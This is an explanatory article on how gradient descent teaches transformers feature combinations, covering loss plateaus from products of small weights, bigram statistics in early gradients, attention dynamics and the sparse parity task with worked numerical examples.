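# How transformers learn combinations of features by gradient descent, and why abilities can appear suddenly

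## Features, gradient descent and why growth from small weights starts slowly

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The function has a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and they learn particular abilities through training instead of having designers program them in. Training starts from random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them in many small steps so that the predictions fit a body of examples increasingly well. Learning theorists study how gradient descent finds the regularities in the examples, in what order, and how long each one takes.

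A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network comes to respond to, such as a direction in the space of inputs, a frequency or a pair of words. A single feature often helps little with prediction. In a film review, the word "not" gives almost no information about whether the critic liked the film, and "good" is only a rough guide, but "not" just before "good" is a fairly reliable sign of a bad review. Features that predict the target only together, or much better together than apart, form a feature combination. Gradient descent tends to find such combinations late and abruptly. The error stays nearly flat for a long stretch of training and then falls quickly, although each weight changes smoothly throughout. Even a model with only two weights behaves this way, and its equations have an exact solution.

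### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents each token, a word or fragment of a word, by a vector. This is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a shared channel. Every layer computes something from them and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next.

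A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications belongs to one neuron.

Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads that run side by side. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (for query, key, value and output), which work in pairs. If x_i is the vector at position i, the head gives each position j up to i the score

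x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The shares for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern. The head then averages the vectors x_j in proportion to their shares, multiplies the average by W_O W_V, and adds the result to the vector at position i. The query-key weights therefore determine which tokens the head reads, and the value-output weights determine what it passes on from them.

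Without attention, a transformer can learn only how likely each token is to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues show, by multiplying out the weights of small models, that a single attention layer adds predictions that depend on a combination of features: the current token and an earlier one.

In both pairs the weights are multiplied together, which strongly affects training. If W_Q is zero, W_K has no effect, because all scores are zero and the head spreads its attention evenly. Likewise, W_V has no effect if W_O is zero.

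### Loss, gradient flow and data with a known structure

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a learning system as the architecture, data, task and learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that is small when the outputs are right. For language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For simpler models, theorists often use squared error.

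The gradient of the loss collects one slope for each weight, namely how fast the loss rises when that weight alone increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η is a small number. In practice, a program estimates the slopes from a random batch of examples at each step. Theorists usually take two limits to make the problem tractable. An infinitely large batch removes the sampling noise, and a vanishing learning rate turns the steps into a smooth curve. The result is gradient flow, a differential equation in which every weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope. Time in this equation equals η times the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit of time is 1,000 steps.

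The starting weights are random numbers, typically drawn from a bell curve around zero, and their typical size is called the initialisation scale. The weights must differ between neurons, because a layer of neurons that started out identical would never become more useful than a single neuron. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove for a broad class of networks, including those with attention, that two neurons or heads with equal weights keep equal weights for the rest of training.

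Researchers can record every weight, slope and loss value at every step of training, which is far more than most sciences can measure about what they study. According to Simon and colleagues, training is still hard to understand because the parts interact in nonlinear ways and no one has yet found a simple description of natural data. Theorists therefore often create their own data.

A task from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) illustrates the advantage of synthetic tasks. The network receives sixteen random numbers and has to copy the first one, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each output after the first depends on exactly two inputs, so the ideal attention pattern is known, and researchers can easily compute what share of its attention the network places on the right positions at any step of training. Nobody knows the ideal pattern for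 text from the web. But synthetic tasks are less general. Simon and colleagues concede that each solvable nonlinear model captures only a small part of what networks do and that these models have not yet produced a common framework, so a result from a synthetic task needs a separate check on language models.

### Three kinds of suddenness

"Emergence" refers to several kinds of curve, which differ in the quantity on the horizontal axis. A theory of one kind explains little about the others.

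In abrupt learning, the training loss stays on a plateau and then drops fast within a single training run. Gopalani and Hu observed this when they trained a transformer with one layer and one head on the summing task. They drew fresh random strings at every step, so the network practically never saw the same string twice, and training loss and test loss coincided. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, while the share of attention on the right positions was already rising. That share went on to climb from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell.

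Grokking is a gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. It needs a fixed, limited set of training examples, which the network can memorise. In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small transformer trained on division modulo 97 reached close to perfect accuracy on the training examples before step 1,000, but reached that level on the remaining examples only near step 1,000,000.

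Studies of emergence along model size compare different models after training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Whether or not scoring explains these jumps, a jump between two model sizes does not imply a jump during the training of either model, or vice versa. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, note that the loss of a single run can plateau and then drop, while losses across model sizes often follow smooth power laws. They restrict their theory to loss over training time, which is also what the two-weight model describes.

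### The smallest model with a plateau

Take a model that multiplies a number x first by a weight a and then by a weight b, and let the target be s·x. The weight a stands for a first layer, b for a second layer, and s for the strength of the relation between input and target. Training should end with ab = s. If x² averages to one over the data, half the mean squared error is

L = (s − ab)²/2

The slope of L in a is −b(s − ab), and its slope in b is −a(s − ab). Gradient flow therefore gives

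da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight. When both are tiny, both are slow, even though the error s − ab is as large as it will ever be. Now let the weights start equal, a = b, in which case they stay equal. Their product u = ab changes at the rate b·da/dt + a·db/dt, which is (a² + b²)(s − ab), and since a² = b² = u this becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

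The exact solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, presented at a conference in 2014. With u₀ for the starting value of the product, it reads

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

For s = 1 and starting weights of 0.01 each, so that u₀ = 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

| Time | Product u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
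| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

In the first two units of time, the product u grows more than fiftyfold, while the loss falls by about one per cent. Between times 3 and 5, the loss falls by nine tenths. Nothing special happens in between. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the constant rate 2s, so a plot of its logarithm is a straight line from the start. The loss barely changes until u is comparable in size to s.

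The product reaches half its final value at the time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

which is 4.6 in the example. With starting weights of 0.0001 each, the product starts at 0.00000001 and gets half-way at 9.2. A start ten thousand times smaller only doubles the wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of u₀. The rise itself does not change at all. From 10 to 90 per cent of the final value it takes ln(9)/s, or 2.2 units of time, in both cases. Smaller starting weights thus make the curve look more sudden by lengthening the plateau in front of a drop that keeps its shape. The strength s has a more direct effect. Halving it to 0.5, with u₀ back at 0.0001, moves the half-way time from 4.6 to 8.5 and doubles the duration of the rise.

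A model with a single weight, w·x, can represent exactly the same functions as a·b·x, but gradient flow gives dw/dt = s − w. The weight moves fastest at the start, when the error is largest, and from zero it gets halfway to s after 0.69 units of time, whatever s is. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) draws the same contrast for whole matrices of weights. One layer approaches its target along a plain exponential curve, while two layers follow an S-shaped curve that can become arbitrarily sharp as the starting weights shrink. The plateau therefore comes from writing the solution as a product, not from the difficulty of the task.

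The two weights don't need to start equal, because gradient flow makes them nearly equal early in training. From the two equations above, the sum a + b grows at the rate s − ab and the difference a − b shrinks at the same rate, so two small random weights are nearly equal in size long before their product matters. Saxe and colleagues also compared their formula with simulated networks that started from small random weights. It was a reasonable approximation, even for a network with a nonlinear function between its layers, though they expected the accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the task.

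### The saddle point at zero

At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. But this point is not a minimum, because a step to a = b = 0.1 lowers the loss. A step to a = 0.1, b = −0.1 raises it, so the loss is shaped like a mountain pass, which falls away along the road and climbs on either side. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction is called a saddle point. Near it the gradient is small, so a run that starts with small weights makes slow progress at first. The weights move away from the saddle point along the one direction in which small deviations grow, and the loss stays on a plateau while this happens.

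The slow start delays learning but does not prevent it. Saxe and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the matrix version of a·b·x, every point with zero gradient is either a best possible solution or a saddle, so there are no worse local minima where training could end. In the two-weight model, a run fails to escape the saddle only if it starts with a exactly equal to −b, which has zero probability when the starting values are random.

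Larger starting weights keep the run away from the saddle. In simulations of linear networks and of a simplified attention layer, Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus gradually shorten as the initialisation scale rises. But the two-weight model suggests that the first layer may learn almost nothing if the weights start large. With s = 1, a = 10 and b = 0, the product closes the gap to its target at a rate of about 100 and is half-way after 0.007 units of time, with no plateau. The first-layer weight, a, only moves from 10 to 10.0005, and nearly all of the change in the product comes from b moving from 0 to 0.1.

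Something similar happens in real networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons is trained to imitate one with three. When they multiply the output by a small factor (0.1), the weights have to grow a lot, and the neurons cluster around the directions of the three they imitate. With a large factor (30), the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move and the neurons keep their random directions. Theorists call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". The network learns features only in the rich regime. Small initial weights favour this regime and also make learning start slowly.

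### Exponential growth and faster growth

Near the saddle of the two-weight model, the weights grow exponentially, as in dx/dt = x. In some networks, the weights grow more slowly at first and then much faster, as in dx/dt = x². This difference strongly affects which feature a network learns.

Suppose two quantities start at 0.01 and 0.02. If they grow exponentially, following dx/dt = x, they reach 1 at times 4.6 and 3.9. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller is at 0.5, so their ratio is still two to one. If they follow dx/dt = x² instead, they reach 1 at times 99 and 49. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller has only grown to about 0.02, and the ratio is 51 to one. Now suppose both are neurons that could fit the same target. Under exponential growth, both would contribute to fitting it. Under dx/dt = x², the larger neuron removes the error that was driving both while the other is still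 small, so the smaller one may never grow.

The square appears as soon as a third weight joins the product. For a model a·b·c·x with three equal weights, gradient flow gives da/dt = a²(s − a³), and close to zero this is s·a². Saxe and colleagues derive the general rule for a product of L equal weights,

du/dt = L·u^(2 − 2/L)·(s − u)

which returns the earlier equation for L = 2 and exceeds exponential growth for every larger L. The dependence on the starting weights changes character as well. With s = 1 and weights of 0.01, the three-weight product is half-way after about 99 units of time, against 4.6 for two weights. With weights of 0.0001 it needs about 10,000 units, against 9.2. The wait now grows in proportion to 1/a₀, where a₀ is the starting value of each weight, and no longer with a logarithm, so the choice of initialisation scale weighs far more heavily on the plateau length.

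We would expect this kind of growth in attention, since a head's output involves query, key and value weights multiplied together. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax. When one head has grown to a size of order one, the others are almost surely still as small as at the start. They therefore predicted that if differences between random starting values cause the later plateaus, adding heads should shorten them, because the largest few of many random draws lie closer together. Their simulations confirmed this. Adding neurons to a two-layer linear network, where growth is exponential, had little effect on the loss curve.

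In a transformer with softmax and trainable embeddings, the weights start growing at different times. When every weight is near zero, a head averages the tokens before it, and Ziyin and colleagues show that only the value-output weights matter at leading order. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, studied the growth that follows in a one-layer transformer trained on random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The embedding and output weights grow exponentially first, escaping the saddle at zero after a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initialisation scale. The query-key weights stay near their small starting size because their gradient vanishes at zero. Training then approaches a second saddle, from which the query-key weights also grow exponentially, at a rate that involves the fourth power of the size the other weights have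 reached. A product of many factors therefore behaves like a product of two once the remaining factors are large, and a head start among the weights still to grow then matters much less than it would if all of them had to grow at once.

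## Word associations that the first gradient steps already find

A transformer can learn some things without relying on a product of small weights. Each layer only adds to the vector at a position, so the current token's own vector reaches the last matrix unchanged, as one part of the sum. If the embeddings keep a fixed size, this route has only one set of trainable weights. Gradient descent trains these weights without a plateau, and its first step already stores a table of word statistics in them.

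### Why the first gradient contains word counts

The simplest next-word model is a table W with a row for each current word and a column for each possible next word. The softmax of row i gives the predicted probabilities for the word after i. Under cross-entropy loss, the slope in a score is the predicted probability of that word, minus one if the word actually came next. The average over a text gives the slope in W_ij:

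P(i) × (predicted probability of j after i) − P(i, j)

P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs in the text that read "i j", and P(i) is the share that begin with i. If all weights start at zero, the model predicts every one of the V words in the vocabulary with probability 1/V. One gradient step then gives

W_ij = η × (P(i, j) − P(i)/V)

Apart from the learning rate, this is a pair count minus the count to expect if every word were equally likely to follow i.

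Take the text "the dog slept the cat slept the dog slept", which has four different words and eight neighbouring pairs. Two pairs read "the dog" and three begin with "the", so at a learning rate of 0.32 the weight from "the" to "dog" becomes 0.32 × (2/8 − 3/32) = 0.05. The whole table after one step is:

| Current word | the | dog | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
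| dog | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| cat | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| slept | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The weights are positive for exactly the pairs that occur in the text. The predictions have hardly changed (the probability of "dog" after "the" is 0.26, up from 0.25, and should be 0.67), but the loss has fallen from 1.386 to 1.339. Under gradient flow, the loss never falls faster than at the start, because it is a convex function of this one table. The model with a single weight w behaved the same way.

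The row for "cat" is half the size of the row for "dog", although "slept" follows both every time. Every slope contains the factor P(i), so associations of rare words grow slowly, and most words in a real vocabulary are rare. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) shows that under Zipf's law, where a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the number of gradient descent steps must grow with the size of the vocabulary. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope, works better with large vocabularies.

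### From word counts to attention

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, did this calculation for a transformer with several attention layers. Their model keeps the causal mask, which hides later tokens, and learns weights for the distance between tokens. It has no MLP layers, and each attention layer has a single head with one combined query-key matrix and one combined value matrix. Each word's embedding is a fixed one-hot vector, with a 1 in the word's own place and zeros elsewhere. All weights start at or very close to zero.

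The exact gradient soon becomes unmanageable because each step changes the predictions that the next step depends on. Im and colleagues therefore keep only its largest part, the leading term, and prove limits on the size of the rest. They derive the leading term by treating the predictions as still uniform and the attention as still evenly spread.

At zero, only the output matrix, which produces the next-token scores, has a nonzero slope. The gradient of the value weights contains the output matrix as a factor, so they first move at the second step. The gradient of the query-key weights contains both the output matrix and the value weights, so they first move at the third. If t stands for the learning rate times the number of steps, the output matrix grows like t. The value weights grow at a rate proportional to t and therefore reach t²/2. The query-key weights grow at a rate proportional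 to the product of the two, t³/2, and reach t⁴/8. The exact factors after s steps are as follows, with C(s, k) for the number of ways to choose k steps out of s:

| Weights | Factor after s steps | Limit of small steps | Factor at t = 0.1 | Statistic of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | sη | t | 0.1 | B |
| Value | C(s, 2)·η² | t²/2 | 0.005 | ΦᵀBᵀ |
| Query-key | (3·C(s, 4) + 2·C(s, 3))·η⁴ | t⁴/8 | 0.0000125 | Q |

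The weights for distance have the same factor as the query-key weights. All layers have the same leading terms, so they start out nearly identical and specialise later.

B is the table of pair counts from the toy example, without the learning rate. Φ covers longer distances. Its entry for two words measures how often one occurs anywhere before the other, compared with the average. A third table, BᵀB, has high entries for pairs of frequent words that tend to follow the same words. In the toy text, "dog" and "cat" are the only pair of different words with a positive entry in BᵀB. They never occur side by side, but both follow "the". On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, B links "red" to "ball" and "truck", BᵀB links "happy" to "sad" and "excited", and Φ links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

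Q combines all of these. The product of BᵀB and Φ scores each pair of an earlier word and the word that actually came next by how often the earlier word precedes that next word or words interchangeable with it. Q assigns this score, after centring, to the pair formed by the earlier word and the current one, and averages over the text. The head begins to attend to earlier words that help predict what follows the current word. This already combines features, though at t = 0.1 its factor is 8,000 times smaller than that of the plain pair counts.

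The fixed embeddings matter here because with trainable embeddings that also start tiny, even the path from current to next token is a product of two small factors, and training begins at the saddle point Chen and colleagues analysed.

### How long the approximation holds

The proof covers a number of steps up to

s ≤ (1/η) × min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

for sequences of T tokens and L layers. Im and colleagues tested a three-layer model on TinyStories with sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, for which the formula allows five steps. The measured agreement lasted far longer. They kept the 3,000 most common words and trained for 100 passes through 65,536 sequences, or 3,200 steps. They then compared learned and predicted weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two matrices that point in the same direction. It never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, where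 the proof does not cover even one step, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35.

Cosine similarity ignores size, so these figures confirm which statistics the weights contain but not the growth factors in the table. A second experiment gives some idea of the sizes. Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one weight matrix at a time in the model with a loss of 5.35. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than a uniform guess. Removing it from one layer's value weights raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from one layer's query-key weights raised it to 5.36 at most. After 3,200 steps, the weights contained the attention pattern that the theory predicts, but it contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions.

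The evidence from a full language model is more indirect. Pythia-1.4B has MLP layers and many heads, so researchers can't read the tables directly from its weights. At checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, Im and colleagues fed it single tokens and compared the resulting similarities between tokens with those computed from web text. Early on, the two agreed strongly in all layers for the embeddings and in all but the first for attention. The agreement then faded, starting with the earlier layers, as the model moved away from these initial word statistics. Heads in a middle layer diverged from each other sooner than heads near the bottom or top.

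### Weights as associative memories

One-hot vectors need as many dimensions as there are words. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, had already shown how a matrix can hold the same kind of table when words have ordinary dense vectors. Let u_i be the input vector of word i, v_j the output vector of word j, and

W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Random vectors in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, with overlaps of about 1/√d. Multiplying W by u_i and then comparing the result with v_j therefore returns roughly α_ij, and the other entries add only a little noise. A matrix of this form is an associative memory. Bietti and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces it automatically, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the same products v_j u_iᵀ, each weighted by predicted minus true probability.

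The inputs to a matrix inside a transformer are usually sums of several vectors, such as one for the word and one for its position. If the position is unrelated to the right answer, it occurs equally often with every answer, so its contribution to the average gradient cancels. In an idealised example with N possible answers, one gradient step with learning rate η gives the right answer a score of about η/N, with errors of order 1/N².

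Bietti and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on random 256-character strings drawn from a set of 65 characters. Most characters had successors with fixed probabilities, taken from Shakespeare, but the successors of a few changed from string to string. To predict these, the model had to look up an earlier occurrence of the character with an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers. It learned the fixed pairs quickly and the lookup more slowly. To analyze this, they simplified the model by freezing the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, replacing the MLP with a linear layer and merging the query and key matrices. When they also froze the output matrix for the first 300 iterations, the query-key weights learned nothing during those iterations. When it was trained, the output matrix found the right associations even with attention spread evenly.

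Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, have since proved that the order in which the layers are trained can be essential. Their one-head model must decide whether a string of any length contains a certain symbol. It solves the task after one step on the output weights, then one step on the attention weights, then further training of the output weights. If the single attention step comes first, starting from evenly spread attention, training fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the initial output weights. Training only one of the two layers also fails. The proof covers only this simple task, but the successful order matches the powers of t in the closed forms.

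Later work relaxes the assumption of fixed, nearly perpendicular embeddings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses gradient descent for factual recall with overlapping embeddings and a limited number of examples, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the optimiser changes the order in which a model learns facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that facts are stored differently when the embeddings are trainable. Each person's embedding became approximately a sum of vectors for that person's attributes, and the MLP only selected the requested attribute. The same frozen MLP worked for entirely new facts when given new embeddings, so it had not stored the old ones. The associative-memory account therefore describes where facts are stored when embeddings cannot adapt, which may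 not be where a language model stores them.

### Attention moves to distinctive tokens and then almost stops

The closed forms describe the first movement of attention. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) follows attention further into training, under stronger assumptions. It studies a one-layer model without position information, on extremely long sequences, and assumes that the decoder, which turns the attention output into next-token scores, learns much faster than attention. It also treats the attention score of each pair of tokens as a separate weight, which removes the product of query and key matrices.

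In this model, attention scores rise for distinct tokens, which occur in the context of only one next token, and fall for common tokens such as "the", which occur with several. (The simplest version of the proof assumes a single common token.) Differences in attention between distinct tokens also grow. If one distinct token is twice as frequent as another, it starts with twice the attention. By the time its score has risen by 1, it has 4.8 times as much attention as the other, according to the formula of Tian and colleagues.

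The growth of the attention scores slows to a logarithmic rate before one token has all the attention. This happens after about 2K·ln(M)/η steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M the size of the vocabulary and η the learning rate of the decoder. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5, that is about 280 steps. By then the decoder predicts well, so little error remains to change the attention scores. With a higher decoder learning rate, growth therefore slows earlier, while attention is still spread over more tokens. Simulations confirmed this, and in small transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the attention in the first layer also became concentrated and then stopped changing. This standstill comes after learning, unlike the plateau that precedes abrupt learning.

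### How neurons come to represent combinations of tokens

*Scan and Snap* has no MLP. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *JoMA*, added one and found that its weights determine the attention scores. Let v_kl be the weight with which neuron k responds to token l, and z_l the attention score of that token for a given current token. Raising either one increases the influence of token l, and the two gradients share most of their factors. For attention without the softmax denominator, this gives

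dz_l/dt = Σ v_kl · dv_kl/dt

with the sum over all neurons k. Integrated from zero, the score z_l is half the sum of the squared weights v_kl. Attention no longer needs an equation of its own. With the softmax denominator, a similar relation requires further assumptions.

For a single neuron without a nonlinear function, the result is

dv_l/dt = Δ_l · exp(v_l²/2)

where Δ_l is large for tokens that are frequent and informative about the target. The exponential comes from attention: the more the neuron responds to a token, the more attention the token gets, and the faster the response grows. Two tokens with strengths 1 and 0.8 illustrate the effect. The first weight grows without limit by time 1.25, when the second has only reached 1.28. The neuron ends up responding to practically one token.

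A nonlinear neuron behaves differently, because its error signal changes as it learns. Near a solution, its weights follow

dv_l/dt ∝ (μ_l − v_l) · exp(v_l²/2)

where μ_l measures how often token l occurs in one group of similar contexts. Each weight now has a finite target. The most frequent tokens of the group approach theirs first, and the others catch up, so attention first narrows and then widens again. In the end the neuron has a positive weight for every token in the group and responds most strongly when many of them occur together. It has come to represent a combination. In the derivation the vector μ has length one, which limits the ratio between the fastest and the slowest rate to about 1.65, so the theory predicts an order of learning more than a wide gap.

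Tian and colleagues argue that this order helps deeper networks. In their synthetic data, a tree of hidden variables generates the tokens at its lowest level. Tokens with the same parent occur together most often, so neurons in the first layer combine them first and come to represent that parent. The next layer can then combine parents in the same way. They trained three-layer transformers on such data with 20 classes and measured how strongly each hidden variable correlated with its best-matching neuron. The correlations were 0.96 to 1.00 for the variables directly above the tokens and 0.68 to 0.81 one level up.

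However, the argument for several layers is qualitative. The equations assume that embeddings are fixed and perpendicular, that attention scores can be adjusted freely, and that the error signal from the layers above has a constant average effect. One-layer models trained on Wikipedia text showed the predicted narrowing and widening of attention, but the effect depended on the learning rate, and it was weaker in the larger pre-trained models OPT and Pythia.

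## Sparse parity, where no single input bit helps

In text, a single word already helps to predict the next one, which makes it easy for a model to start learning. In the task called sparse parity, no single input bit helps to predict the label. The input consists of n random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label y is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits are relevant. The case k = 2 is a simpler version of the film review example, in which one bit records whether "not" is present, the other records whether the adjective is "good" or "bad", and only their product shows whether the review is positive or negative.

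In a sparse linear map, the target is a weighted sum of a few inputs, and each of those inputs correlates with it. In parity, even someone who knows every bit except one relevant one can guess the label correctly only half the time, because the missing bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and flipping it flips the label. A table of counts between single bits and labels, like the one the first gradient step extracts from text, would therefore show no correlation beyond sampling noise.

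A small number of examples is enough to identify the relevant bits, though. With n = 101 and k = 4, there are 4,082,925 possible sets of relevant bits, and each random example rules out any given wrong set with probability one half. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is about four in a million, so a program that checks the sets one by one would need only 40 examples. Gradient descent needs far more because it has to find the relevant bits from average slopes.

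### Why relevant bits get a larger first gradient

Take a neuron that computes a·ReLU(w·x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, w·x is the weighted sum of the bits and a is the output weight. While the network's output is still close to zero, the slope of the squared loss in the weight w_i is

−a × average of (y · x_i · active)

where "active" is 1 for examples with w·x > 0 and 0 for the rest.

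The product y·x_i contains k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because x_i then appears twice and x_i² = 1, and k + 1 bits if bit i is irrelevant. Whether the neuron is active correlates slightly with a product of a few bits, and this correlation shrinks quickly as the number of bits in the product grows. The weights on relevant bits therefore get larger gradients, even though no single bit correlates with the label.

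The sizes are easy to calculate if all starting weights are equal and n is odd. The neuron is then active exactly when most bits are +1. Let the majority function be +1 in that case and −1 otherwise. The average of this function times a product of j different bits is called its Fourier coefficient of degree j. It is zero for even j, and for odd j its size is

C((n−1)/2, (j−1)/2) / C(n−1, j−1) × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1)

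where C(n, j) is again the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The slope is half the coefficient times the output weight, since "active" equals one half plus half the majority function. For n = 101 the coefficients have these sizes:

| Relevant bits k | Coefficient for a relevant bit | Coefficient for an irrelevant bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.0008 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.000025 | 32 |

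Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call the difference between the two the Fourier gap. With exact averages, one step would be enough to tell the relevant bits apart in both rows. (For odd k, both coefficients vanish by symmetry, and the neuron needs unequal weights or a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum.)

In practice, gradient descent estimates the averages from samples. The error of an average over B random samples is about 1/√B, so it shrinks to the size of the relevant coefficient after about 160 samples for k = 2 and 1.5 million for k = 4. Going from two relevant bits to four makes the coefficient 99 times smaller, so gradient descent needs roughly 10,000 times as many samples. In general, the coefficient shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of samples needed grows like n^(k−1).

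These samples can be spread over many small steps. The systematic part of the gradient adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The relevant weights therefore slowly separate from the others while the loss barely changes.

### Hidden progress in experiments

Barak and colleagues looked for this process in 15 kinds of network, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with specially chosen nonlinear functions, and a simplified transformer. The inputs had n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and every batch contained fresh examples. For each combination of these settings, at least 5 of 25 random starts reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at a suitable learning rate. Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. In nearly all cases,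 the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell abruptly.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation for a curve like this, blind search, in which random noise moves the weights until they happen to hit a solution. A blind search has the same chance of success at every moment, so some runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights and different training examples also took similar times, so the starting weights mattered much more than the noise. Blind search also would not explain why the training time depends so strongly on k, since a random start almost never lies close to a solution.

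They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. A quantity that rises during the plateau like this is called a progress measure. This one can be computed without knowing the relevant bits, but it only shows that some weight is moving far from its starting value. Someone who didn't know the task could not infer from it what the network was about to learn. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking when the networks trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples.

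An idealised network shows why accuracy lags so far behind the weights. It divides the input into k blocks with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. If training maximises the average product of output and label, the irrelevant weights do not change, because their contributions average to zero. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. The same equations describe a product of k small weights that is far from its target. When k = 3 and the relevant weights are equal, each weight x follows dx/dt = x².

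To get the signs of the sums right, each relevant weight must outweigh the combined noise from its block. With three blocks of 100 bits, equal starting weights and favourable signs, the accuracy develops roughly as follows. Time is given as a share of the time at which the relevant weights would become infinite:

| Time | Relevant weight, as a multiple of its start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
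| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled and the accuracy has risen by 0.2 percentage points. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of at least 3, the plateau's share of the training time approaches 100 per cent as the blocks get longer.

### A limit for all methods that use averages

The statistical-query lower bound, a classical argument from learning theory, limits how much a better network or learning rate can shorten the wait. It covers every algorithm that gets its information about the data only from averages, such as the average of y·x_i·active, each measured with some error. Gradient descent with a noisy gradient is one of these algorithms, since each slope is an average.

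The argument relies on different parities being uncorrelated, meaning that the products of two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. As a result, the squared correlations between a bounded function and all parities add up to at most one. If answers may be off by 0.01, a single question can therefore distinguish at most 10,000 parities from noise, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. For all the others, "zero" is an acceptable answer. With n = 101 and k = 4, an algorithm may need about 400 questions to cover the 4 million candidates. With k = 10, it may need almost two billion.

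More precise answers reduce the number of questions needed, but each answer requires more samples. The number of questions times the number of samples per answer must be at least about C(n, k), which grows like n^k for fixed k. The training times Barak and colleagues measured come close to this limit.

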